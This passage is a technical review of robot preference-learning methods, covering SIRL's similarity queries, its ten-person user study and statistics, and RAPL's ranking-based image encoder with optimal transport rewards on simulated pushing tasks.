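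The answers to similarity queries don't depend on anyone's reward, so they don't need to be divided among rewards. Bobu and colleagues count this as one of SIRL's main advantages.

### Where SIRL failed

With 100 similarity queries on the arm, SIRL without pre-training predicted preferences no better than chance, even when the reward head was trained on more preference answers. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the frozen encoder.

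The encoder is so poor at this point because 100 similarity answers carry at most 158 bits, while the arm's encoder has about 3.1 million parameters. It can probably satisfy all the answers in many ways, most of which have little to do with the table or the laptop. The 100 preference answers also hardly affected the preference-trained encoders, which performed about as well as Random. But these encoders were not frozen, so later preference answers could still change them.

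Freezing therefore relies on the encoder already being good. In the ablation, a set of runs in which Bobu and colleagues changed one part of each method at a time, SIRL did better overall when frozen, while all the other encoders did better unfrozen. This suggests that SIRL's encoder, once it had enough data, was good enough that further training on a few preference answers mostly made it worse. Someone with a real robot doesn't know the true features, so they can't compute FPE to check whether their encoder is that good. They could instead hold out some preference answers and test whether the frozen encoder does better on them than an unfrozen one.

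### When reconstruction helps

Pre-training SIRL's encoder as a VAE raised its TPA in GridRobot but made little difference to its FPE. On the arm, pre-training worsened both scores with 1,000 queries. With only 100 queries, the pre-trained version performed about as well as the VAE alone, so the similarity answers had added little.

The VAE performed comparably to the other baselines in GridRobot but far worse on the arm. From this, Bobu and colleagues infer that it is hard to learn a useful starting point through reconstruction when the input has many correlated dimensions. A network that must compress 2,037 numbers into six will reduce its error most by storing the overall pose of the arm, because that pose affects so many of the inputs. The height of the hand accounts for roughly one of the 97 numbers in each state, so getting it slightly wrong adds almost nothing to the VAE's error.

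Training on the similarity answers then has to undo part of what the VAE has learned. On the arm, training with 1,000 answers worked better from a random initialization than from the VAE. Neither SinglePref nor MultiPref benefited from VAE pre-training, so Bobu and colleagues left it out of their main results.

### Why an untrained encoder did so well

The Random encoder often beat the encoders pre-trained on preferences, which surprised Bobu and colleagues. Both kinds received the same preference answers during reward learning, but the preference-trained encoders had also received up to 1,000 more during pre-training. In the cases where Random did better, those extra answers left the robot worse off than if it had not used them.

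Their explanation is that preference training can build spurious correlations into the encoder, and that starting with the wrong features is worse than starting from scratch. Suppose height and laptop distance usually rise together in the training trips. An encoder trained on the steamy-day preference for both may store only their sum. The owner of the favourite mug, who wants one low and the other high, would then have to teach the robot to separate the two.

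This account fits the scores, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Too few answers per simulated person could also make MultiPref's encoder noisy without any spurious correlation. One could test the account by changing the trajectories to break a suspected correlation, as Hwang and colleagues did when they swapped the colours of the cubes. Bobu and colleagues drew their training and test trajectories from the same set, so such a correlation would hold in both.

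### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison was generous to the baselines in several ways. SIRL, SinglePref and MultiPref received the same number of answers. The encoders within each world had the same architecture, and each method ran in the best configuration found for it. MultiPref also had a favourable set of training people, whose rewards combined the same four features as the test rewards. A real designer couldn't count on that.

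Answering the same number of similarity and preference queries may not require the same effort. For a similarity query, a person has to watch three trajectories and compare three pairs, rather than the two trajectories and one pair in a preference query. The simulation doesn't capture this difference because simulated people take no time to answer.

Random and the VAE used no human answers for their encoders, so the total amount of human data differed between methods. With 1,000 similarity answers and 50 preference answers for each of the 20 test rewards, SIRL used 2,000 answers in total, while Random used 1,000. The similarity queries added 50 answers per reward, so a comparison at equal total effort would give SIRL 50 preference answers per reward and Random 100. If a robot only ever had to learn one reward, all 1,000 extra answers would go toward that reward. SIRL's advantage at equal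 numbers of preference answers therefore matters most when people will reuse the encoder for many rewards.

A more serious concern is that the simulated person judges similarity by distance in the four true features, and SIRL's loss trains the encoder to reproduce similarity as distance between embeddings. An encoder that outputs the four features and sets its two spare numbers to zero would therefore pick the same pair as the simulated person in every query. Multiplying the features by a large enough constant would also satisfy the margin for any finite set of queries without ties. This encoder would have an FPE of zero, since a linear regression could recover the features by dividing by the constant.

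The preference baselines had no such advantage on FPE. Their simulated people also gave consistent answers that matched the loss, but the SinglePref example shows that an encoder can predict every preference and still lose the separate features. FPE therefore partly measures what SIRL is trained to do. TPA is the fairer score because none of the encoders had trained on the test rewards.

The simulation shows that SIRL can recover features from raw inputs and up to 1,000 answers when its assumption holds that people judge similarity by one fixed distance. This is an achievement on the robot arm, where the solution exists but training has to find it among 2,037 inputs. The simulation doesn't test whether real people judge similarity this way, and they may not. The scale of each feature matters too. If someone measured angles in degrees and distances in grid squares, the angle would decide almost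 every answer.

### What kind of transfer the experiment tested

The experiment tested reuse only across rewards with different feature weights. All 20 test rewards were linear combinations of the same four features, in the same world as the similarity queries, though one might value distance from the laptop and another penalise it. Bobu and colleagues did not add an object, move an encoder from one world to the other, or give the simulated person a fifth feature.

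By the count above, most of the 490 GridRobot trajectories would have appeared in the similarity queries, so the encoder was tested on new preferences about mostly familiar trajectories. The arm was a harder test because many of its test trajectories were new. A thousand queries can include at most 3,000 trajectories, and there were 10,000 pairs of start and goal positions. The new trajectories still came from the same procedure for bending shortest paths.

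The test rewards were also simpler than many real preferences. A person may want the mug at least 20 cm from the laptop and not care about distances beyond that, so the reward is not linear in distance. The head has two hidden layers and could learn such a rule, but none of the test rewards required one.

A reward learner given the four true features would be a useful baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one. It would have only four weights to fit, and its TPA would show how much accuracy the preference answers allow with a perfect representation. Suppose SIRL reached 0.90 with 50 answers. If the learner with the true features reached 0.91, the encoder would be nearly as good as the true features, and the remaining errors would mostly come from having too few preference answers. If it reached 0.99, most of the errors would come from the encoder. The existing baselines show that SIRL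 is better than the alternatives, but they can't distinguish between these two cases. Bobu and colleagues say only that SIRL's features are better aligned with the true ones, not perfectly aligned.

TPA measures only how well a reward ranks existing trajectories. No robot in these tests planned a motion to maximise the reward it had learned, so the simulated comparison did not test whether SIRL's encoder narrows the gap between accuracy and behaviour that Tien and colleagues found in all three of their benchmark tasks.

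## The SIRL study with ten people

The simulated person judged every query by the same features on the same scales. Real people are less consistent, so Bobu and colleagues also ran a study in which ten participants answered queries about the simulated Jaco arm. The participants were six men, three women and one non-binary person, aged 20 to 28, from the campus community. Most had a technical background, and the researchers caution that the results apply to that population rather than to people in general.

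### What the participants did

The experimenters removed the human figure from the scene and kept only two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Participants could drag the scene to change the viewpoint and replay each trajectory. A line traced each path; Bobu and colleagues had found that this made trajectories easier to compare.

The experimenters explained the two features and gave example preferences, much like the favourite mug and the espresso, without favouring any of them. Each participant practised, answered 100 similarity queries, and only then was assigned a scenario. In one scenario, there was smoke in the kitchen, so the robot should stay high above the table. In another, there was smoke and the mug was empty, so the robot should stay far from the table and close to the laptop. Six of the ten scenarios involved both features. Each participant then answered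 100 preference queries.

This order kept the assigned preference from influencing the similarity answers. But the participants already knew which two features were supposed to matter, and Bobu and colleagues concede that they had almost "engineered" the representation they were trying to recover. The study can therefore show whether people's imperfect answers are good enough to teach an encoder two known features, but not whether similarity queries would uncover a feature the designer hadn't thought of.

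The ten participants gave a total of 1,000 similarity answers, as many as the largest simulated training set. Bobu and colleagues used these answers to train one shared encoder without VAE pre-training, the version that had done best on the arm. They compared it only with the random encoder, which they considered the strongest realistic baseline, and not with a self-supervised encoder or one trained on people's preferences.

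### What the encoder learned

SIRL's encoder predicted the true features about twice as well as the random encoder, measured by feature prediction error (p < .0001). The random encoder was untrained, so it is a weak baseline, but the result does show that the participants' answers contained usable information about the table and the laptop.

To measure test preference accuracy (TPA), Bobu and colleagues trained a reward on 70 of each person's preference answers and tested it on the other 30, then repeated this with 50 different splits. Each test answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, so averaging over the splits makes it steadier, although every split reuses the same 100 answers. They also ran a version with simulated preference answers for ten different rewards, and one in which the encoder was trained without the test person's similarity answers. SIRL had the higher average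 TPA in all three versions.

| Preference answers | Similarity answers used | Difference in TPA | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | All ten people's | F(1,18) = 6.02, p = .025 | 1.1 |
| Real | The other nine people's | F(1,18) = 4.75, p = .043 | 1.0 |
| Simulated | All ten people's | F(1,18) = 16.11, p < .001 | 1.8 |

F compares the difference between the two methods with the scatter of scores within each method. The last column is calculated from F, assuming ten scores per method. A gap of 1.1 means SIRL's average was 1.1 standard deviations above Random's. That is large by the usual conventions, but Bobu and colleagues call the effect much smaller than in simulation. Both can be true because if people's scores typically differ from the average by three percentage points, a gain of only three points gives a standardised gap of 1. The paper's text doesn't state the accuracies.

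If anything, the study should have been easier than the simulation, because it used the same number of similarity answers and had only two features to find. Noise in the answers is therefore a likely cause of the smaller effect, and Bobu and colleagues partly blame the interface. Switching to simulated preference answers slightly improved both methods, so people's preference answers were noisy too. The researchers did not report the reverse test, with simulated similarity answers and human preference answers, which would have shown how much accuracy was lost to errors in judging similarity.

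### Testing on a person left out of training

In the held-out test, Bobu and colleagues trained the encoder on nine participants' similarity answers and learned a reward from the tenth participant's preference answers. They did this once for each participant. The results were nearly the same as those from the encoder trained on all ten participants' similarity answers.

This is the study's direct evidence that an encoder can work for a new person, who then has to answer only preference queries. The simulation couldn't provide this evidence because the same program had answered all the similarity queries.

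This was a fairly easy test, though. Each participant's answers made up only a tenth of the training data, so removing them would matter little unless that person judged similarity very differently from the others. The tenth participant had also heard the same explanation of the two features as the other nine. It would be harder to learn suitable features for someone who cared about, say, the arm's speed when none of the others did.

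### How strong the statistical evidence is

The reported F(1,18) suggests that Bobu and colleagues treated paired results as independent. Each of the ten people has one score with SIRL and one with Random, so an analysis that pairs the scores would have nine degrees of freedom for error. The reported 18 is what the analysis would have if the 20 scores came from 20 different people. The paper says only that method was a factor in the analysis, so this is an inference from the numbers.

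Suppose three people score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 with Random, and 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 with SIRL. Each person gains exactly 0.05, which a paired analysis would detect. In an unpaired analysis, the differences of 0.10 between people would largely obscure that gain. If people in the study who did well with one method also tended to do well with the other, the mistake would have made SIRL's advantage look less certain than it was.

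Two problems also make the p-values less trustworthy. With three tests, a strict (Bonferroni) correction requires p to be below .017, and only the result with simulated preferences passes. More seriously, all ten of SIRL's scores with real preferences depend on one shared set of similarity answers, and in the held-out test, any two encoders shared eight of their nine teachers. The p-values therefore reflect how much results vary among people who state preferences, but are little guide to how results would change if ten other people answered the similarity queries. The study gives reasonable evidence that similarity answers from novices can help, but only a rough idea of how much.

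### Similarity also depends on weights

SIRL's appeal rests on the idea that a person's similarity answers don't depend on what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise lists similarity queries as feedback that improves a representation but doesn't directly teach a reward.

A small example shows that the independence can't be complete. In it, three trajectories have the feature values A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 0.8), where the first number is table distance and the second is laptop distance, both measured from A. For a person to whom laptop distance matters twice as much, the scale of the second feature doubles.

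| Pair | Distance | Distance with the second feature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| B and C | 1.28 | 1.89 |

Doubling the weight on laptop distance changes the most similar pair from A and C to A and B, though weighting it 25% more than table distance would be enough. To pick the most similar pair, a person must decide how many centimetres of table distance matter as much as one centimetre of laptop distance. The weights in a reward express much the same judgment.

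Some participants reported trouble with this trade-off. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity queries might therefore depend partly on preference. They also acknowledge that similarity queries, like preference queries, are harder to answer when several important features change at once.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that Amos Tversky rejected treating similarity as distance in 1977, partly because people's judgments depend on context. In 1986, Robert Nosofsky showed that distance can match human judgments very well if each dimension is rescaled with weights specific to the context. Doubling the laptop feature is one such rescaling.

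A moderate change of scale does SIRL little harm. If the encoder stores twice the distance to the laptop, the reward can compensate by halving the weight. The direction of a preference doesn't matter either. Someone who wants the mug near the laptop and someone who wants it far away can agree completely about which trips are alike, because squaring a difference removes its sign. This is an advantage over asking for preferences, where these two people would give opposite answers.

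The encoder can fail to learn a feature whose weight is close to zero. If laptop distance counts for a tenth as much as table distance, it will rarely decide an answer, and the encoder can match nearly all the answers without representing it. A person who is thinking only about smoke might answer this way, and similarity queries would then fail to capture laptop distance, just as preference queries would.

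Bobu and colleagues reply that a reward for one task may ignore features that matter in others, while a similarity judgment implicitly reflects the whole range of tasks a person has in mind. This is plausible for someone who has lived with a robot for a year, since a feature has to matter on only some days for its average weight to be well above zero. In the study, however, the range of tasks came from examples the participants had just heard, so it didn't test this claim. One could test it by giving people the same similarity queries before and after assigning them a scenario, and counting how many answers change.

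SIRL did slightly better for the six people whose scenarios involved both features, table distance and laptop distance, than for the whole group. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have entangled the two, which would happen if it stored some blend of them more accurately than either one alone. With six people, this is only weak evidence of entanglement.

### Making the queries easier to answer

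Some participants found the two-dimensional display deceptive and judged similarity differently depending on the viewpoint. From directly above, trips along the same route look the same whether they pass 10 cm or 30 cm over the table. A view level with the table can hide a difference in distance from the laptop. Two people with identical preferences could therefore give different answers if they rotated the scene to different angles.

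Recording people's screens while they answer similarity queries would show whether they look at the scene from more than one side. Researchers recorded screens in this way for *FARPLS* (2024), a system for labelling preferences between robot trajectories. Participants labelled 36 pairs of pick-and-place trajectories, and the researchers then used the recordings to help them recall how they had made each comparison.

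Participants' answer times also varied between queries. Bobu and colleagues propose using answer time as a sign of confidence, so that slow answers count less in training. In the example above, a person might hesitate if C were at (0, 0.98), where the two closest pairs are nearly tied. But a careful participant who replays all three trajectories is also slow, and probably more accurate than one who guesses immediately. The interface would have to record time spent watching separately from time spent deciding.

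Another way to avoid the trade-off is to ask about one feature at a time. *AlignFace* (2026), a study of how people judge faces, asked participants which of two faces was more like a reference face, either overall or in one of 20 attributes. After quality checks, the researchers kept 8,880 ratings of overall similarity from a study with 78 people, and 72,450 ratings of single attributes from a study with 611. Asking attribute by attribute took about eight times as many ratings and people. It also required a list of attributes, which SIRL is supposed to work without.

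Bobu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the robot builds the representation in rounds. It would use its current estimate of the important features to choose the next queries, and as the estimate improved, the queries could concentrate on one feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) develops a related idea for preference queries. Its model gives each feature in each query a number for how strongly it influences the person's answer. The robot sets these numbers before it asks, by assuming which features the person will attend to, and picks the query whose answer should reveal the most about the reward. This favours pairs of trajectories that differ in the features the robot wants to learn about. Similarity queries would still be hard to answer in the earliest rounds, because the robot would not yet have a usable estimate of the features.

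### Sharing the cost

Each of the ten people answered 100 similarity queries, which is a lot to ask, and the total of 1,000 would be far too many for one household. But many people can share the encoder, and the average falls to ten queries per person with 100 users and one with 1,000. The held-out result suggests that most users would not need to answer any.

Whether the shared similarity queries are worthwhile depends on how many preference queries the encoder saves each person. If it saved 20, the savings would offset the shared queries once 50 people used the encoder, or 75 if a similarity query took one and a half times as long to answer as a preference query. The study didn't measure the saving, because it compared the encoders with the same number of preference answers. At equal total effort, Random would have had 170 preference answers per participant and SIRL 70.

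Sharing also means combining answers from people who weigh the features differently. Suppose that one person pairs A with C and another pairs A with B. In the triplet loss, the two terms that compare these pairs from A are

$$\max(x + \alpha,\, 0) + \max(-x + \alpha,\, 0)$$

where x is the squared distance from A to C in the embedding minus the squared distance from A to B, and α is the margin. The sum can't fall below 2α, and it equals 2α for any x between −α and α. No encoder can satisfy both people, but one that puts B and C equally far from A does as well as possible on these terms, and it can still keep both features. Disagreement of this kind is fairly harmless. A feature that only one person in ten cares about is at more risk, because the other nine will call trajectories alike even when they differ in it, and training on those answers tends to shrink it.

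### Studies since 2023

No later study appears to have asked people explicit similarity queries about robot trajectories, though a small one could easily have been missed. The closest is *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which sought a varied set of walking gaits so that a damaged robot could switch to one that still works. In each query, the respondent sees three trajectories and picks the most similar pair and the most different pair. The answer ranks all three pairs and carries up to 2.58 bits, compared with 1.58 for a SIRL query. But the experiments used 25,000 triples, and a program answered every query by comparing the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. The results therefore share the main weakness of SIRL's simulation.

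Wang and colleagues replaced the triplet loss with one that may suit real people better. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with similarities in place of rewards, to give each possible answer a probability. When two answers are nearly tied, each gets a probability close to one half, so the model can represent two people who disagree. They report better results than with a margin-based loss, but their program never made a mistake, so they didn't test this advantage.

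In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) wanted to find the patterns that a swarm of simple robots can form, such as milling in a circle. Brown was also an author of SIRL, but the two chose to have a person assign an image of each pattern to a known class or a new one instead of asking about triplets. A program then builds triplets by taking two patterns from one class and a third from another. If a person sorts 30 images into three classes of ten, there are 135 pairs within classes and 20 images from other classes to match with each pair, which makes 2,700 triplets. Showing the same images three at a time, once each, would produce ten.

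That saves an impatient person a lot of effort, but it works only if behaviours fall into distinct kinds. Trips past a laptop vary continuously. If the boundary between "near" and "far" were at 20 cm, a program would treat 19 cm and 21 cm as different, and 21 cm and 80 cm as alike. Mattson and Brown later replaced the human answers with self-supervised learning in a project on swarms, *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025). They report that it represented the possible behaviours more accurately than hand-crafted measures did.

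*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) collected far more answers than SIRL did to the same kind of question, though about videos of people rather than robots. Participants watched three short videos and picked the odd one out. The researchers used 24,096 triplets from 200 videos to fine-tune a video model, and tested it on 50 other videos. Every pair of training videos came up at least once, and on average between three and four times, so the researchers could see how often people considered two videos alike. SIRL's random queries provide no such repetition. The researchers also told participants to focus on what the people in the videos were doing, so, like SIRL's experimenters, they influenced how participants weighted different features before anyone answered.

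*Improving through Interaction* (2026) offers one way to measure the burden that queries place on people. Its participants ranked three robot trajectories at a time by preference, for tasks such as handing over a spoon or making a happy gesture, and rated how easy the ranking was under three ways of choosing the queries. The researchers limited each query to three trajectories to keep the mental effort down. SIRL's participants also compared three trajectories at a time, but their queries were random. Nobody seems to have measured whether better-chosen similarity queries would be easier to answer. Other researchers have tried to avoid the burden altogether by getting similarity labels from rankings of videos or from the behaviours that people choose to try out.

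## RAPL: rankings of videos used as similarity data

SIRL's encoders took joint and object positions as input, which a simulator can report exactly. A robot in a real kitchen has to work from camera images, in which a laptop looks different as the light and the angle change. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which trains an image encoder on a person's answers.

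RAPL starts from ResNet-18, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Tian and colleagues replace its final layer with one that turns each video frame into 32 numbers, and they train only this layer. It has about 16,000 parameters, compared with 3.1 million in SIRL's encoder for the simulated arm, so training it might take far fewer human answers. But the new layer can only recombine what the rest of the network already extracts, so if the pre-trained network gives two frames the same output, human answers can't teach the new layer to distinguish them.

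In RAPL, people rank videos by preference instead of judging which ones are alike. RAPL also replaces the trained reward head with a fixed formula that compares the robot's video with an expert's.

### Agreement on triplets

The alignment formula of Bobu, Peng and colleagues compares the robot's embedding with the person's features, but nobody can write those features down. Tian and colleagues instead use a definition that needs only the person's answers to questions, adapted from *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023).

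Given three objects i, j and k, a person can judge whether i is closer to j than to k from their own sense of similarity, and a program can answer the same question by measuring distances between embeddings. For n objects there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such questions, and the alignment between the person and the program is the share on which they agree. With four objects there are 12 questions, so agreement on nine of them gives an alignment of 0.75. Alignment compares only the answers, so it can be measured even though the program uses 32 numbers and the person uses something nobody can inspect.

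Sucholutsky and Griffiths also worked out why agreement should save human effort. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering triplet questions about it. If the two disagree on a fraction ε of triplets, each answer carries only this many useful bits:

$$1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

With 90% agreement, an answer carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement. With 75% agreement it needs 5.3 times as many, and with 50% the answers carry no information. Below 50% they become useful again because the student can reverse them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments and found that the best-aligned networks were far better at learning new categories from a few examples.

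For robots, Tian and colleagues replace the objects with videos. They describe an encoder φ by the set of triplets in which it places the first video closer to the second than to the third:

$$S_\phi = \{(i, j, k) : d(i, j) < d(i, k)\}$$

Here i, j and k are videos, and d is the distance between two videos' embeddings under φ. The aim is to find a robot encoder whose set of triplets differs as little as possible from the person's. There are infinitely many possible videos, so the robot has to learn from a sample of triplets.

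### From a ranking to a similarity answer

RAPL doesn't ask the person which videos are similar. The person ranks three videos from best to worst, and the training program treats the ranking i, j, k as the answer "i is closer to j than to k". It then uses the Bradley-Terry formula with distances in place of rewards:

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i, j)}}{e^{-d(i, j)} + e^{-d(i, k)}}$$

If the best video is at a distance of 0.10 from the second-best and 0.45 from the worst, P is 0.59. Training adjusts the encoder to raise this probability, which pulls the two better videos together relative to the worst one. SIRL's triplet loss is similar but stops adjusting the encoder once the difference between the two distances exceeds a margin.

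This reading of a ranking is always correct if "similar" means "similar in reward". Suppose the three videos have rewards of 8, 5 and 1. The best is 3 away from the second and 7 away from the worst. The second video's reward always lies between the other two, so the best is always closer to the second than to the worst. The worst is likewise closer to the second than to the best, but RAPL doesn't train on that comparison. Leaving it out may be wise, because two bad videos can be bad in quite different ways.

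The best of three randomly chosen videos may still be poor, though. If all three show the robot failing, the program will treat the least bad failure as the anchor and pull the second-best towards it.

### Optimal transport between two videos

The formula needs a distance between whole videos, but the encoder only embeds single frames. Tian and colleagues therefore compare videos using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Comparing the tenth frame of one video with the tenth frame of the other would penalise a robot that does everything right but slightly late.

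Each frame of the robot's video starts with an equal share of weight, like T equal piles of sand, and each frame of the other video has room for an equal share. A transport plan μ specifies how much weight moves from each robot frame t to each frame t′ of the other video. Moving it costs more if the two frames have very different embeddings. The best plan is

$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c(t, t')\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

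where c is the cost, such as the cosine distance between the two embeddings, and every row and column of μ must add up to 1/T. The total cost of the best plan is the distance d between the videos. (The extended version, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, prints d with a minus sign, which would make similar videos the most distant, so this is presumably a slip.) Solving the problem exactly is slow for long videos. Tian and colleagues therefore add a term that favours spread-out plans, which allows a fast approximation called Sinkhorn's algorithm.

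The same plan also provides the reward. If the other video shows an expert doing the task as the person likes it, then each robot frame earns

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c(t, t')\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

An example with two videos of two frames each shows how this works. Every frame has a weight of one half. In the tables below, each row is a frame of the robot's video and each column is a frame of the expert's.

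| Good attempt | Expert frame 1 | Expert frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Robot frame 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

| Poor attempt | Expert frame 1 | Expert frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Robot frame 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the good attempt, the best plan matches frame 1 with frame 1 and frame 2 with frame 2. The reward for each robot frame is −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05, so the total is −0.10. The opposite matching would give a total of −0.90.

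In the poor attempt, the robot begins well but makes little progress, so its second frame still looks more like the expert's first frame than the second. But the best plan matches the frames as before, because the swapped matching would cost 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. The first robot frame earns −0.05 and the second earns −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.40, totalling −0.45. If each robot frame could use the nearest expert frame, the total would be −0.35. The rule that every expert frame must receive its share of weight therefore penalises the robot for leaving out the second half of the task.

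Tian and colleagues supply ten expert demonstrations. After each attempt, the program compares the robot's video with the demonstration that has the lowest transport cost, so the robot isn't penalised for following one expert's route rather than another's. The demonstrations define good behaviour, and the encoder determines which differences from them reduce the reward. If the encoder ignores the colour of the objects, the reward doesn't fall when the robot pushes a red block where the expert pushed a green one.

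### What the reward ignores

Optimal transport treats a video as an unordered collection of frames. If the robot in the good attempt did everything backwards, the two rows of costs would swap, along with the rows of the plan, and the total would still be −0.10. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small grid example in which a robot that visits its subgoals in reverse earns the same reward as one that visits them in the right order. The paper names RAPL's reward among those with this weakness.

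A simple fix is to let the plan match only frames that occur at about the same time, as *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) does. But this assumes that the robot and the expert work at the same speed, and it fails if the expert pauses. Huey and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the robot has matched all the expert's frames so far in the correct order, whatever their timing. On ten simulated manipulation tasks with badly timed demonstrations, their reward led to an average score of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method, where 1 is the expert's score. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ordered measure in a system that generates preference labels without people, and it also cites optimal transport's trouble with order.

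Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, found that the importance of order depends on how the robot learns. Rewarding closeness to the expert was often enough when the robot learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, but rewards that ignored order led to little or no progress when it had to explore for itself.

RAPL's robots still learned when they explored with such a reward, possibly because the starting position in pushing tasks already imposes much of the order. The objects begin away from the goal, so a robot can't easily produce the expert's frames in reverse. The studies of order also mostly tested the reward with encoders that were not trained on human judgments, so they don't show how an encoder like RAPL's would do. Relying on either explanation would be risky for making coffee, where the cup has to be in place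 before the machine starts.

### Pushing objects in simulation

Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL in X-Magical, a simple two-dimensional world where a robot pushes objects into a goal region. A program with a known reward took the place of the person. In the avoiding task, the simulated person wants the object to reach the goal without entering a forbidden zone:

$$r^*_{avoid} = -d_{goal} - 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}(d_{zone} < d_{safety})$$

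Here d_goal is the object's distance from the goal. The second term subtracts 2 whenever the object is too close to the zone. In the grouping task, there are two objects, and the simulated person wants the robot to push them together rather than one at a time:

$$r^*_{group} = -\max(d_{goal,1}, d_{goal,2}) - \|p_1 - p_2\|$$

The reward falls as the distance between the two objects or the distance from the goal to the farther object increases. So a robot that delivers one object perfectly before fetching the other scores badly for most of the video.

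The simulated person ranked 150 triplets for each task. Tian and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a policy, the program that chooses the robot's actions, to maximise the transport reward. The policy received the exact positions of everything in the scene, and only the reward used images. A real camera-based robot would not have these positions, but providing them means that differences in success come from the reward and not from how well each policy interprets images.

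With RAPL's reward, the robot succeeded in about 80% of attempts at avoiding and 60% at grouping, about as well as with the true reward. It reached 70% success at avoiding after 10 rounds of training, compared with 100 rounds with the true reward. The expert demonstrations may explain the faster learning, since they show the robot a route to the goal, while the true reward only scores its current position.

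One of the competing rewards used temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), a self-supervised method that trains an encoder to match corresponding moments in different videos of the same task, which teaches it to measure progress. The encoder learned from 500 demonstrations, but the TCC reward was high whenever the objects approached the goal, even if they went through the forbidden zone. When Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference, so that only progress mattered, RAPL with 150 new rankings matched TCC's final success rate.

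The other main baseline was direct reward prediction, the approach of Christiano and colleagues. It used the same pre-trained network and 150 rankings as RAPL. In X-Magical, its rewards for the example videos were nearly as good as RAPL's, but it failed on a harder task.

### The Franka arm

For the harder task, Tian and colleagues simulated a Franka robot arm that had to push two objects together across a table. Trained with RAPL's reward, the arm succeeded in about 70% of attempts, again comparable to its success rate with the true reward. With the competing rewards, its success rate never got much above 10% in the same training time.

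Direct reward prediction failed in a similar way to the feeding robot studied by Tien and colleagues. After 350 rounds of training, the robot's behaviour scored highly on the learned reward, but its true success rate was still near zero because the learned reward was wrong. Maps of the image areas that contributed most to the embedding showed that the network responded to the robot arm and the background, whereas RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects, the points of contact and the goal region.

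Doubling the rankings to 300 helped direct reward prediction somewhat. Tian and colleagues report that RAPL with 150 rankings still outperformed it by 75%. If that is a relative difference, direct prediction reached about 40%. RAPL also did surprisingly well with far fewer rankings, as Tian and colleagues reported in 2024:

| Rankings | Success rate in Franka grouping |
|---|---|
| 150 | About 70% |
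| 100 | About 65% |
| 50 | About 58% |
| 25 | About 45% |

So the first 25 rankings did most of the work, and the last 50 added only about five percentage points.

A cluttered version of the task added four cubes and varied the colours of the objects. The simulated person wanted only the two rectangular blocks pushed to the goal together, disliked the cubes being moved, and didn't care about colour. The arm also had to learn to grasp one block and push the other with it, since it couldn't push a block steadily with its fingers. RAPL succeeded in about 65% of attempts, and the baselines again succeeded in about 10% at most.

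Because the experimenters knew the true reward, they could also compare it with each learned reward frame by frame. For each of 100 videos, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rewards, which is 1 if both rank the frames in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives the averages. "Transport" means the optimal transport reward with expert demonstrations.

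| Method | What trained the encoder | Reward | Grouping | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | ImageNet, then 150 rankings | Transport | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Direct reward prediction | ImageNet, then 150 rankings | Learned | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| MVP | Filling in hidden parts of video frames | Transport | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| MVP, fine-tuned | The same, then images of the task | Transport | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| R3M | Videos of daily activities, with descriptions | Transport | 0.03 | −0.17 |
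| ImageNet | Labelled photographs | Transport | −0.09 | −0.02 |

A correlation of only 0.59 came with a success rate close to that of the true reward, while direct prediction's correlation of 0.38 came with almost no successes. As with the feeding robot, a score on existing videos does not reliably predict what the robot will do, and a modest difference in correlation can accompany a large difference in behaviour.

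All these results were obtained with a simulated person who never made a mistake. The experimenters also used the true reward to select videos whose rewards were spread about evenly. They couldn't do this with a real person, and a random sample might consist mostly of failures that are hard to rank.

### Was it the encoder or the reward?

RAPL trains the encoder in a new way and also builds the reward differently from direct prediction. The methods in the table that share its optimal transport reward isolate the effect of the encoder, since they use the same reward formula and the same kind of expert demonstrations. The ImageNet version is the closest comparison because RAPL starts from the same network before training on any rankings. In Franka grouping, a version with the TCC encoder also failed. In these tasks, demonstrations and optimal transport were therefore not enough without an encoder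 trained on the person's rankings.

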